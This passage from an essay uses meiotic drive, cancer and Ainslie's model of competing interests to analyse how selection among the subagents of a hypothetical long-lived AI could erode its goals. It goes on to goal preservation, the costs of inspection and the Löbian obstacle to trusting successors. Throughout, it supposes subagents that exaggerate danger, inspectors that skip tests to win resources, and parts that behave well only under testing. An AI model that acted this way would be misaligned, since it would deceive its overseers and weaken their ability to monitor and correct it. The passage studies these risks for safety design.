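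Scott and West also estimate how much distortion remains while new selfish genes keep appearing. Suppose that a fraction *θ* of the genome would benefit from a distortion of size *k*, and that new distorters and new suppressors arise at the same rate per gene. If distorters appear one at a time, the long-run average distortion is about

*k* × *θ* / (1 − *θ*).

In women, the genes that would benefit from a surplus of daughters make up about 4 percent of the genome, so the average distortion would be about 4 percent of *k*. If half the genome would benefit, the parliament would give no protection on average. Genome size doesn't matter in this approximation, because a larger genome produces more distorters and suppressors in the same proportion.

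The model supports Leigh's argument for genes that distort a trait, but Scott and West exclude meiotic drivers that gain their advantage by disabling rival sperm or eggs. Many drivers work this way, including the t-haplotype. The t-haplotype also shows that suppression is not guaranteed. Presgraves and colleagues report only one possible suppressor of it, even though it is ancient and researchers have searched widely. They say it is unclear why suppressors evolve against some drivers and not others.

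The suppressor doesn't always come from the majority either. A driver directly displaces the genes next to it on the rival chromosome, but it harms genes on other chromosomes only by making the offspring less healthy. When drive is weak, a suppressor close to the driver can therefore have a better chance of spreading than one farther away. Similarly, the guardian's engineers might learn more about a cheating forecaster from the forecasters that compete with it for the same budget than from a million subprocesses that the cheating barely affects.

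### Shuffling and bundling

Recombination, the swapping of segments between the two copies of a chromosome during meiosis, also makes lasting alliances between genes difficult. A gene has different neighbours in different descendants, so it does well in the long run only if it works with most of them. Recombination also lets selection act on a harmful gene separately from the useful genes beside it.

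The t-haplotype avoids this because five of its segments are inverted relative to the ordinary chromosome, which prevents most swapping and keeps the poison and the antidote together. As a result, the block also accumulates harmful mutations that recombination would otherwise help remove. In the guardian, an alarmist forecaster that always comes with an excellent map is a similar bundle. Pairing the forecaster with other maps, and the map with other forecasters, would show which of them was responsible for the pair's success.

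But mixing also helps selfish genes spread. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, explain that such genes need sex between unrelated individuals to reach new lineages. A selfish gene confined to an asexual lineage declines if its carriers do badly. Likewise, if the scheduler copied subagents only as complete units, a cheating module would spread or decline with its subagent. If the scheduler instead built new subagents from parts of several old ones, the module could move into healthier subagents and outlast the ones it had weakened.

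### Drivers that go unnoticed

Presgraves and colleagues conclude that meiotic drive is more common and widespread than biologists used to think. A driver is easy to miss if it is weak, if a suppressor silences it, or if it has already replaced every alternative version. Researchers often discover hidden drivers by crossing populations, because the offspring can inherit a driver without its suppressor, or together with a chromosome from a population that lacked it.

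One example is *Dox*, a gene in a species of fruit fly. When it is active, more than 80 percent of a male's offspring are daughters. This rarely happens in nature, because most flies also have *Nmy*, an altered copy of *Dox* that produces small pieces of RNA which silence the original. Suppressors quite often derive from the genes they silence. Software defenders can similarly use a sample of a harmful program to recognise others like it.

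A variant in the guardian can also become hidden once it has spread completely. When every forecaster is an alarmist, alarmists no longer gain share, and a monitor for fast-growing variants will detect nothing. Engineers could imitate the biologists' crosses by running an archived forecaster alongside the current ones under the same scheduler. If the archived version lost share although its forecasts were at least as accurate, the scheduler would be favouring something other than accuracy.

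Some things copy themselves without doing serious harm. Transposable elements, pieces of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places in a genome, make up 30 to 80 percent of many animal and plant genomes. Ågren and Clark note that the Norway spruce has about as many genes as thale cress, a small weed, but a genome roughly 100 times as large, mainly because of these elements. Some organisms have put them to use. For example, part of the machinery that makes human antibodies came from one. The guardian might similarly accumulate vast numbers of useless files while its effective goal stayed the same.

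At the other extreme, a driver could in principle destroy its species. If a gene on the Y chromosome made males father only sons, it would spread until there were too few females for the population to survive. Selection among the parts would not stop it, because the gene would keep its advantage until the population died out.

### Selection inside one body

Drivers spread over generations of animals, but cells can evolve within a single life. This is a closer parallel to the guardian, which would be a single long-lived whole with no offspring. When a cell divides, it occasionally makes mistakes in copying its DNA. If a mistake makes a cell divide faster or survive longer, that cell leaves more descendants than its neighbours. The descendants of one such cell form a clone.

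Mutant clones become common with age, even in healthy people. Large clones in the blood are rare before age 40, but about one person in ten has one by their seventies. In the oesophagus, clones with mutations in cancer-related genes can cover much of the lining by middle age. Most of these clones never become cancers. Mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* are among the most successful at spreading in the oesophagus, yet they are more common in its normal lining than in its cancers. A clone can therefore spread by outcompeting its neighbours without progressing towards cancer. Likewise, an inspector who found one lineage of subprocesses taking over a department would need to check what it did before concluding that it was dangerous.

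A cancer is a lineage of cells that escapes the normal limits on growth. Selection then favours descendants that get more nutrients or avoid the immune system, although the cancer may die with the body it kills. Natural selection among bodies can improve defences against cancer only if cancer reduces the number of children people have. Cancers that appear after people have had their children have very little effect on that number, which is one reason the defences fail more often in old age. The guardian's safeguards could have a similar weakness if engineers tested them only on systems that ran for a few years.

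### How bodies control their cells

Animals usually begin life as a single cell. Suppose that one percent of a parent's cells are cheaters that would crowd out the others. If each child grew from 1,000 of the parent's cells chosen at random, nearly every child would start with some cheaters, about ten on average. If each child grew from one cell, 99 in 100 children would have no cheaters, and the other would consist entirely of cheaters and would probably die. Because of this narrowing to a single cell, called a bottleneck, bodies differ in whether they contain cheaters instead of nearly all containing a mix, and selection can act on that difference.

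Early in development, many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm. A mutation in the skin or the liver then can't reach the next generation, however much the cells carrying it multiply. The few exceptions include some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils that spread from one animal to another as living cells. One of the dog cancers has outlived the dog in which it began by thousands of years. The guardian would have a similar problem if a subagent could copy itself to outside computers before the scheduler ended it.

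In the body, tumour suppressor genes slow or stop the division of damaged cells. The best-known, *TP53*, can also make such a cell destroy itself. A cancer usually needs several mutations to get past these safeguards, and a large AI would benefit from similarly layered checks. If each subprocess had a one in ten million chance per year of evading every check, a system with a million subprocesses would average one escape per decade, and a system with a hundred million would average ten per year. Adding an independent check that caught 99 percent of the escapes would bring the larger system down to one per decade. If the new check missed the same cases as the old ones, it might catch almost none of the escapes.

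Large animals suggest that such adjustments are possible. If every cell had the same chance of starting a cancer, whales would get far more cancer than mice, because they have many more cells and live much longer. Across species, however, body size is only weakly linked to cancer, a puzzle called Peto's paradox. Larger species have had millions of years to evolve stronger defences. Elephants, for example, have about twenty copies of the tumour-suppressor gene *TP53*, while most mammals have one. Within a species the link is clearer. Taller people have much the same defences as shorter people and a somewhat higher risk of cancer. A guardian that grew from a million subprocesses to a hundred million without new safeguards would be more like a tall person than a whale.

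### Two parallels with gradient hacking

A mesa-optimizer that deliberately resists training, using gradient hacking to protect its goal, is a little like a cancer, which resists cell death and evades the immune system. Circuits that resist passively, persisting only because training can hardly change them, are more like meiotic drivers. These circuits could later evolve more elaborate resistance.

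Both parallels are speculative, and the one with cancer is fairly loose. Cancer cells vary, and those that the immune system misses leave more descendants. This seems closer to the stubborn circuits than to a planning optimizer, because a cancer doesn't anticipate the immune system's next move. In drive, two versions of a gene compete for the same place in a sperm or egg, but a network undergoing gradient descent usually has only one version of each connection. Drive is therefore more like the guardian's scheduler, which chooses between rival copies of a forecaster, than like training.

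Gradient descent also has no direct equivalent of recombination. Dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step, might have some of the same effects, because the parts of a would-be hacker wouldn't always be active together. But it might also favour hackers with spare copies of their essential parts, and those hackers would be harder to remove.

### What carries over to software

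The parliament of genes works because a driver harms the other genes through the offspring they share. The guardian's parts don't share their success in this way. When alarmist forecasters keep people in shelters needlessly, the people suffer, but the program that schedules hospital repairs still gets the same computing time. Even if a million subprocesses could suppress the alarmists, selection wouldn't favour the ones that did. The designers would have to give some parts the job of suppression and reward them with computing time for doing it well.

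Evolution also produced the body's defences by trying them in very many organisms, most of which have no descendants today. A single guardian has no such history, so copying a biological mechanism may achieve little. For instance, if the guardian restarted each department from one randomly chosen subprocess, it would sometimes choose an alarmist and fill the department with alarmists. In animals, selection would tend to remove the unlucky offspring, but in the guardian someone would have to check the chosen subprocess before the restart.

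On the other hand, designers have options that evolution lacks. They can read a file, correct it and restore an earlier version, whereas a body has no clean copy of its original genome to consult. They can also keep a lottery fair by drawing the random numbers where no subprocess can affect them, so nothing like the t-haplotype could bias it. This advantage is greatest for ordinary code and stored text, and much smaller for learned circuits, which engineers can copy exactly without knowing what they do.

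Genes and cells also can't plan. The t-haplotype has apparently escaped suppression for a very long time without information about how suppressors work. A capable subagent might read a safeguard's description and look for a way around it on the first attempt, so we can't use the slow pace of biological arms races to predict how quickly one could develop inside the guardian.

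## Comparing with competing interests in the human mind

Unlike genes and cells, people can plan, but they regularly act against their plans. Someone who resolves on Monday to stop smoking may smoke on Friday, regret it on Saturday and resolve to stop again. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains this as competition between interests within one person, so we can also compare the guardian to a human mind.

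### Interests that live on reward

In the account Ainslie summarises in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2003), everything a person could do next competes in an internal marketplace, and reward selects among the options. An interest is a set of behaviours that aim at the same reward, such as smoking or staying healthy. Interests that earn reward persist, and the rest fade. Ainslie rejects the idea of a ruling self that gives orders to the parts. In a review of his book *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures (2002) describes the will itself as a bargaining situation in which interests "compete for selection and, so, for survival".

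If one interest were always the strongest, it would win every time and nobody would waver. Ainslie's explanation of wavering depends on how the value of a reward falls with delay. He proposes a hyperbolic curve,

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *V* is the reward's present value, *A* is its size, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience.

Suppose a very impatient person has a *k* of 1 per day and can have either 50 units in 10 days or 100 units in 15 days. Today the smaller reward is worth 50/11, or 4.5, and the larger is worth 100/16, or 6.3, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10 the smaller reward is available immediately and worth 50, while the larger is still five days away and worth only 16.7. The preference reverses on day 6, when both are worth 10, although neither the rewards nor the person's information about them has changed.

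Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, doesn't allow this. If value fell by 10 percent for each day of delay, the larger reward would be worth 1.18 times as much as the smaller one on every day until the smaller one arrived.

Ainslie reports that hyperbolic curves fit the choices of people and animals better than exponential ones. Animals also sometimes choose in advance an option that will stop them from taking the smaller reward later, which would be pointless if their preferences never changed.

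### Personal rules as a truce

A person making a plan and the same person later having to carry it out share some goals but not others. Ainslie calls this "limited warfare" between successive states of one person, and he thinks willpower is a truce between them. The truce is a personal rule, such as never smoking, which turns each choice into a test of whether the person will keep the rule in future.

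Grouping choices helps because of the shape of the curve. Suppose the choice between 50 units now and 100 units in five days comes up every day, and *k* is still 1. Someone who decides one day at a time takes the 50, but someone who decides for 43 days at once values always waiting slightly more at the time of the decision. If *k* is 0.25, deciding for four days at once is enough. With exponential discounting, grouping would make no difference. Ainslie cites an experiment in which students chose the larger, later payment more often when they decided for five weeks at once than when they decided week by week.

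But a person who makes a rule for herself on Monday can still break it on Friday. To show what might maintain the truce, Ainslie asked a conference audience to imagine a game in which each person in turn says "cooperate" or "defect". A player who defects gets one euro. If she cooperates, everyone in the room, including her, gets ten cents. Cooperating therefore costs her 90 cents, and it pays only if it leads more than nine later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. Nobody can punish a defector, since each person plays once, but a defection makes later players less hopeful and so less willing to cooperate. Similarly, a smoker who lapses while trying to quit has less reason to expect success, and so has less to lose by smoking the next day.

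The truce can fail if a person finds an exception, such as a holiday, that doesn't seem to count as breaking the rule. It can also hold too well. Ainslie lists four side effects of relying heavily on rules. Choices become rigid, because each one matters more as a test than as an experience. A single lapse can destroy a person's hope of self-control in every similar situation. People have an incentive not to notice their own lapses. And explicit criteria replace subtle ones, so a dieter may count calories and neglect nutrition. He argues that in extreme cases the result is a compulsive disorder.

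The last two side effects could also appear in the guardian. If a rule lets it order people into shelters only when a river passes a fixed mark, the rule is easy to check for a thousand years. But departments that benefit from full shelters would then also benefit if the gauge read high and nobody checked it.

### Bidding for control

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a society of many agencies in *The Society of Mind*. Kaj Sotala quotes a passage from it in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, an essay on why people fail to do what they think best. Minsky was getting sleepy while working on a problem, so he imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. This made him angry, and the anger kept him awake. In his terms, the agency for Work had used Anger to stop Sleep.

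Minsky argues that a Work agency able to switch off Sleep directly would be too dangerous, because the body would soon wear out. Evolution removed such direct connections, and the agencies came to influence each other indirectly, including through fantasy and deception. Similarly, even if a designer stopped the guardian's subagents from suspending each other, a flood planner could still keep a rival busy by sending it false alarms.

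Sotala combines this with a model from neuroscience in which different brain systems send bids to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help select actions. The winning bid inhibits the others. A strong habit, such as checking a phone when bored, can outbid a better plan for years. Sotala also describes "protectors", whose bids carry extra weight because they guard against outcomes that were once disastrous. In his example, a boy learns at home that refusing requests is unsafe, so a protector makes him agree to them. As an adult he agrees to too much. To solve the problem this causes, a second protector makes him avoid people, and when that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed.

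More recent work examines how the brain chooses between systems. In one common account, control shifts towards whichever system has been making more reliable predictions. In *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025), monkeys could learn the value of particular stimuli through one system or of particular actions through another. In the control group, shifts towards the more reliable system were faster.

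Rewarding departments for reliability seems safer than rewarding them for reporting danger, but a department could still succeed by making its predictions come true, as in the betting market. For example, it could confine people to shelters, where their movements are easy to predict.

### The case for a single valuation system

Many economists would explain the same behaviour without competing interests. A person might have one stable set of preferences but make mistakes or learn something new.

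Ainslie objects to the first explanation because random errors would produce the wrong pattern. If value fell by 10 percent a day in the earlier example, the two rewards would be worth 17.4 and 20.6 ten days before the smaller one arrived, and 50 and 59 when it arrived. Errors of a fixed size would therefore reverse the preference more often when both rewards were far off, because the gap is smaller then, but people and animals are more likely to switch as the smaller reward gets close.

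His reply holds if the errors are random but not if they are systematic. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked 500 people to value delayed payments and also immediate payments that required similar arithmetic, such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4 percent, which is worth about $31. People undervalued the immediate payments that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern without any delay. Economists often measure a special preference for immediate rewards with a number that equals 1 when there is no such preference. For these immediate payments the number was 0.85, which economists would normally interpret as strong evidence of the preference, although here it could only reflect mistakes.

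The two kinds of valuation correlated at 0.34 across people, which is high for this field but leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. The team also found that people who were confident in their choices discounted delayed money almost exponentially. These experiments used money and food-delivery vouchers, so they are weaker evidence about cigarettes.

Enke and colleagues don't claim that every apparent reversal is a mistake, and they found that experiments avoid the problem if they delay both rewards equally. The lecture notes *Time Preferences* describe one such experiment with thirsty people. When they chose between juice now and twice as much in five minutes, 60 percent took the smaller amount. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30 percent did. Changing tastes are a poor explanation for the difference, because they should push choices in both directions.

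New information is harder to rule out. Someone who plans to save and then spends the money may have learned that the car needs repairs. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, consider experiments in which people choose in advance and again after learning more. For a common class of preferences, such choices rule out consistent preferences only if people always reverse their earlier ranking of some pair of options, which is rare. Casari and Dragone (2015) followed people's plans over several dates and found widespread reversals that neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting could explain. Many people also wanted to keep their options open.

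Brain imaging hasn't settled whether the brain values immediate rewards separately. Some researchers find a single system that represents the value of all rewards, while *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* reports a separate signal for immediate value that often opposes the choice favoured by long-term value. Ainslie's theory doesn't depend on separate regions, because the competing interests he describes can arise from one reward process whose valuations change as rewards get closer. A person whose brain had a single value signal could therefore still make plans and abandon them.

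I think the evidence that reversals happen is stronger than the evidence for Ainslie's explanation of them. His bargaining theory has the least direct support, and he says the most convincing evidence for it comes from thought experiments. His work is useful to an inspector because it shows that a single scoring function doesn't guarantee consistency over time. If the guardian discounted hyperbolically, it might plan for years to strengthen a dam and then spend the money on something more immediate when the work was due to start.

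### Drift and addiction over a lifetime

For the guardian, changes that last for decades matter more than reversals that last an afternoon. Psychologists often measure the stability of personality or values by giving the same people a questionnaire twice and correlating their scores. A high correlation means that people kept roughly the same order, so the most cautious person at 30 was still among the most cautious at 50. The correlation would be perfect even if everyone became 10 points more cautious. The guardian is the only one of its kind, so it can't be ranked against others, and its engineers would have to compare its choices with a fixed record of its earlier ones.

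Stability over a human life is also weak evidence of stability over a thousand years. Suppose the correlation across one decade were 0.8 and each decade's changes were independent of earlier ones. The correlation would be 0.33 after 50 years, 0.11 after a century and practically zero long before the thousand years were over. People may instead have stable traits that they tend to return to, in which case the correlation would level off. Studies of individuals can't test this beyond a lifetime.

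Addiction is the clearest human case of one interest gaining lasting control. *Disorders of compulsivity* (2024) points out that people with alcohol use disorder keep choosing to drink despite knowing how much harm it will do. One explanation distinguishes goal-directed control, which considers what an action will lead to, from habitual control, which repeats what earned a reward before. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (2025) reports that studies have found weaker goal-directed control in alcohol use disorder, gambling disorder, binge eating and obsessive-compulsive disorder, often in proportion to severity. These findings don't show whether the weakness causes the disorder or results from it.

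*Disorders of compulsivity* lists three possible faults. The habit may have become stronger, goal-directed control may have become weaker, or the process that chooses between them may be damaged. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (2024) found some evidence for the third in obsessive-compulsive disorder, where a connection involved in shifting from habit to planning was weaker than normal. Engineers who found the shelter department dominating the guardian would have to distinguish the same three faults. Shrinking the department would do little good if the problem was in the scheduler, because the scheduler would soon let the department grow again.

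### From divided minds to divided machines

If people are so divided, a complex AI might be too divided to pursue anything consistently. Sotala takes this possibility seriously but doesn't find it very reassuring. He thinks much human inconsistency is socially useful, since a person whose neighbours punish some desire benefits from hiding it while still keeping it. An AI trained for a single objective might have little reason to develop such conflicts, while one trained to please everyone with its answers might have more.

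Sotala also sees a dilemma in how a mind allocates control. Suppose one part has become obsessed with details that no longer matter, and a separate mechanism keeps giving it priority. The other parts can correct the mistake only if they can change that mechanism, but then each has a reason to seize it and keep itself in charge. He concludes that the first superintelligent AI may well be too badly organised to take over the world. But he expects that AIs can become far more unified than people, and that after enough attempts somebody will build one that is.

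The Astral Codex Ten essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* suggests that training may first give an AI reflexes and only later a planner, which initially does worse than the reflexes at most tasks. The AI would then need a policy for when to follow each, and might sometimes show weakness of will. The essay argues that single-minded AIs will probably arrive eventually, as planners improve. But a superintelligence that never stopped learning would keep forming new reflexes, and its planner would have to compete with them.

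### Where minds and software differ

An interest in smoking competes with a person's other interests for control of the same body, and it can grow only by taking a larger share of that person's time, not by copying itself. Human interests therefore resemble the guardian's learned circuits, which persist and grow stronger without reproducing. The scheduler can copy the guardian's forecasters by the thousand in an afternoon, so the months or years that a habit takes to dominate a person are a poor guide to how fast a forecaster could spread.

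A brain can't inspect or restore an earlier version of itself, so a smoker trying to quit has to rely on rules, medicines or promises to friends. The guardian could reload an archived copy of itself. It could also store a rule where no later version could edit it, so keeping the rule wouldn't depend on bargaining between successive versions. But a rule that nobody can renegotiate may become as rigid as a compulsion. If the guardian could still edit the rule in its six hundredth year, it would be relying on the judgement of whichever parts controlled it by then.

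## Judging whether the system would protect its own goals

A superintelligence might be able to prevent its later versions from wanting anything different, rather than having to bargain with them as a person trying to quit smoking does. If the guardian could foresee that alarmist forecasters would one day fill the shelters needlessly, its goal of keeping people safe would give it a reason to stop them now. This is the strongest reason to expect that internal selection will never become a serious problem, because the guardian would use its full intelligence to defend its goals.

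### The argument from goal preservation

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function scores outcomes by how desirable they are. A system that chooses actions by their predicted results can foresee that its present goal will usually be better served if it keeps that goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity. He considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself exactly has little reason to care about any particular copy.

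In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes precautions such a system would take, such as storing copies of its data in several places, checking them for errors, and defending itself against intrusion and deception. A file containing the guardian's written goal could easily last a thousand years this way. Alarmist forecasters never touch that file, but they distort the guardian's estimate of the danger. Omohundro's argument covers this distortion too, because he expects systems to protect whatever they use to measure their success.

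A system might not always protect its existing goals. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro mentions that a system might delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of storage and seems unlikely to be needed. It might also adopt a taste for revenge to deter its enemies. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, likewise argue that an AI might change its goals to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. A guardian without rivals would rarely need to change its goals for these reasons, but after five quiet centuries it might consider deleting a part that takes up a lot of storage and applies only to asteroids.

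A more important limit is that Bostrom's argument applies only to final goals. He expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns. Nearly all of the guardian's parts work on subgoals, such as forecasting floods, so goal preservation gives the guardian no general reason to stop those parts from changing.

The argument therefore rules out a harmful shift through internal selection only if five premises hold:

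1. The system has a definite goal.
2. It foresees that some of its parts could take over.
3. It can detect the parts that are doing so.
4. It can suppress them at an acceptable cost.
5. Selection doesn't change the guard, meaning the parts that do the detecting and suppressing.

If each of the five premises has a 90 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, there is a 59 percent chance that all five are true. If any premise is false, the guardian's goal might still last, since selection might be weak or harmless, but the designers would need some other reason to expect it to.

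### Is there one goal to protect?

Omohundro argues that a system would develop a definite goal because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. In his talk, he imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy. A system that examined itself would try to remove such inconsistencies, and in the limit it would act as if it had a single utility function.

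Bostrom doubts that this pressure is general. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and avoids the effort of removing them. But even if a guardian has no rivals, its own subagents could exploit it. If the guardian would pay a little to move its boats from north to south, then from south to east, and then from east back to north, the department that moves them could collect a fee at every step.

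Even without circles, the guardian might not have a single goal. Suppose one department cares only about people's safety, another cares only about their freedom of movement, and the guardian changes a policy only if neither objects. The present policy scores 5 for safety and 5 for freedom, and a stricter one scores 8 and 4. The freedom department would block a switch to the stricter policy, but if the stricter policy had come first, the safety department would have blocked a switch to the present one.

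No series of changes can lead this guardian back to a policy it has given up, because it never accepts a change that makes things worse by either department's standard. Yet no fixed weighting of safety against freedom explains its choices. If it valued the present and stricter policies equally, it would trade the stricter one for a policy that scored 5.5 on both safety and freedom, since that policy is better than the present one on both counts. But the safety department would block that change.

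In this case, the guardian's goal exists only in the balance between its departments. If selection made the freedom department slower to notice threats to freedom, the balance would shift even though both departments kept their aims. Only the freedom department would have a reason to prevent this. Each department might also be a balance among thousands of smaller parts, in which case an inspector would have to repeat the test at each scale.

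Departments with vetoes have a reason to become more unified. Suppose one proposal adds 3 to safety and takes 1 from freedom, and another adds 3 to freedom and takes 1 from safety. Each department would block one of them, but both would gain 2 if they accepted the pair. If they could make binding deals, they might agree on a fixed rate of exchange between safety and freedom, and the guardian would then have a definite goal to protect. But the rate would probably depend on how powerful each department was when they made the deal, so earlier selection could have influenced it.

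Distance also makes it harder to maintain a single goal. Suppose the guardian has a station near Neptune to watch for asteroids. Radio signals take about four hours each way, so if the station's scheduler ran one round a minute, about 500 rounds would pass before the station got an answer from Earth. That is more than enough for a rare part with a 10 percent advantage to take over. The station would have to decide for itself what the guardian's goal required, and its decisions might come to differ from those made on Earth.

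### Foreseeing and detecting a takeover

The guardian could easily foresee the general danger, since it could think of these arguments at least as well as people can. Omohundro points out that markets and evolution put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, while an AI studying its own design can look for weaknesses nobody has exploited yet. The guardian could also avoid some risks altogether. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might choose not to develop technologies that threatened it. Such a guardian might never create subagents that could copy themselves.

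The guardian could also act early. Suppose that a harmful variant starts as one part in a million and has a 1 percent advantage in each hourly round. If the guardian inspected a random thousand of its parts each day, it would have an even chance of examining at least one copy within about three weeks. By then the variant would make up less than 0.02 percent of the population, and the guardian could still remove it with little effort.

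But the guardian could examine a copy without recognising that it is harmful. It might not understand a forecaster's learned circuits, so it would have to judge the forecaster by its record. Suppose that individual forecasts typically miss by 10 percent in either direction, and that an alarmist's are also 1 percent too high on average. The guardian would need about 400 results before that bias was twice the typical error in the average. Daily forecasts of river levels would produce that many in just over a year, but forecasts of once-in-a-century floods would produce only about ten in the guardian's lifetime.

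Detection is even harder if the suspected part can plan. The guardian does its thinking with its parts, so if its best epidemic planner begins to slant its advice, the guardian has to judge that advice with weaker planners or with copies of the same one, which may share the fault.

### What it costs to keep parts in line

The guardian can use far more computing time than any ordinary part. If its million subprocesses each use an equal share, it could investigate a suspect with a thousand times the computing time the suspect itself uses, and this would take only 0.1% of its total. It couldn't investigate every subprocess this way. Even if checking a subprocess's work took only as much computing time as the work itself, checking all of them would double the computing time the guardian needs.

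Checking decisions at random takes less work than checking all of them, but it misses some failures. If the guardian checks one percent of a subagent's decisions, a subagent that sometimes acts against the guardian will do so about 100 times, on average, before it is caught. This may be acceptable if the subagent is padding its budget, but not if it controls a dam, where a single failure could cause a flood.

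Omohundro expects a rational system to divide resources among its subsystems until an extra unit would contribute equally in each. By this rule, the guardian should stop adding inspection once the same computing time would protect more people elsewhere. It would therefore tolerate some selfish parts. This might be sensible if it could estimate the long-term harm from those parts, but the harm is easy to underestimate if it builds up over centuries.

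The guardian could reduce the need for inspection by managing its subagents more closely. Suppose it starts a subagent to collect boats for an evacuation, and then the storm turns away. A managed subagent, which its parent process can edit, restrict and end, stops when the parent tells it to. An unmanaged subagent is free to pursue its aim by any means and can refuse to be changed, so it has a reason to keep collecting boats and perhaps to exaggerate the storm.

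Close management can make a subagent less useful, because a rule meant to exclude a few harmful plans may exclude many good ones too. If the boat collector may not contact other departments, it can't lobby them for a larger budget, but it also can't learn that one of them has boats to spare. A scheduler that rewards results would then favour the subagents with the loosest restrictions. Over many rounds, the guardian could lose much of its control without deciding to give it up.

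Some restrictions don't have this drawback. A route planner that can't affect its own budget has no reason to spend time trying. The guardian could also choose subagents that are honest, open about their plans and willing to accept correction, and then give them more freedom. This would avoid the drawbacks of close management, but only if the guardian could distinguish subagents that have these traits from those that only show them during tests.

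How much the system's parts would scheme against each other is also unclear. On one view of the human mind, planning uses so much of the brain that it can plan properly for only one goal at a time. The other goals compete for attention through simple associations, without plans against each other. Self-deception about status may be an exception, since people often seem to seek status without admitting it to themselves. If the guardian's goals took turns using a single planner, its parts might have little ability to plot. But a guardian handling floods and epidemics in many places would probably run thousands of planners at once.

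Departments can also restrain each other without a single manager at the top, as the safety and freedom departments did with their vetoes. This removes the risk that one part will seize the top position, but it leaves no part with the job of protecting the guardian's goal as a whole.

### Who inspects the inspectors?

The guardian also consists of subprocesses. Suppose it has a thousand inspectors, and each day the scheduler copies them in proportion to the number of inspections they complete. One inspector skips a slow test and so completes 1 percent more inspections than the others. After 694 days, half of the inspectors will skip the test. The guardian could then appear to have improved, because it will complete more inspections and find fewer faults, but it will find fewer because it misses more.

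Unlike genes that suppress a selfish gene, inspectors gain nothing from doing their job well unless somebody builds a reward into the scheduler's rule. The guardian could reward them for each fault they find, but they would then gain by reporting faults that don't exist. It could instead plant known faults and reward inspectors for catching them, though this would favour inspectors that are good at spotting planted faults.

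The simplest protection would be to exempt the guardian from selection and run the same inspectors for a thousand years. But the parts they inspect would keep changing, and inspectors written in the first year might not understand a planner written in the six hundredth. The guardian would eventually have to replace its inspectors, and it would need a reason to trust the new ones.

### The difficulty of trusting a successor

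One way to be sure of a replacement would be to prove that it is safe. But the guardian can't check each of the replacement's future decisions in advance, because a more capable successor will think of things its predecessor didn't. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the aim as to trust a future self to apply its intelligence to our goals without having to predict exactly what it will do.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) examined this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A "tiling" agent approves successors much like itself, including in its goals, so the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. Suppose the guardian acts only when it can prove in some formal system of logic that the action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule. To approve the successor, the guardian has to prove that any action its own system proves safe really is safe.

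This runs into Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. For any statement, if a system strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. A system that could prove all of its own proofs sound could therefore prove everything, including that a dam with a hole in it is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The guardian could avoid it by giving its successor a weaker logic that the guardian can prove sound. But each successor would need a weaker logic than the one before, so replacing the inspectors once a year would require about a thousand levels.

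Later work has found partial ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper in which every agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, and the agents' power to prove things never falls below a chosen level. It also discusses simpler remedies, such as letting the successor prove theorems but not act, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

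If self-trust is too easy, an agent can instead put off an important task forever. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a model in which naive approaches either prevent an agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites or allow this endless delay. For example, the guardian might postpone repairing a dam because it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the repair gets done. Tomorrow's version could use the same proof to postpone it again.

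*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when applied to agents that reason about themselves in this way, and presents two logics that avoid the problem. But a safe logic doesn't solve the whole problem of choosing a successor. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results up to 2019 covered only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as agents that accept any option above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, adds that a desirable property usually can't be shown to carry over to successors by itself, because the argument depends on other properties of the agent that must also carry over. A proof that the guardian's inspectors will stay honest might therefore have to cover the scheduler that allocates their resources too.

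The practical importance of this work is uncertain. The online discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* includes an admission that solving the Löb problem may not bring a safe AI any closer. Engineers already replace important software without proving that it is safe, and the guardian could also rely on tests and past experience. But its error rate would have to be very low. If it made one revision a day, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing a disastrous mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in a thousand years would be about 31 percent.

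### Small errors that accumulate

Earlier work by Everitt and colleagues showed that the ability to self-modify does no harm to a perfectly rational agent that anticipates the effects of each change and judges them by its current goal. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) found that this guarantee disappears if the agent's choices can fall short of the best one by even a small amount.

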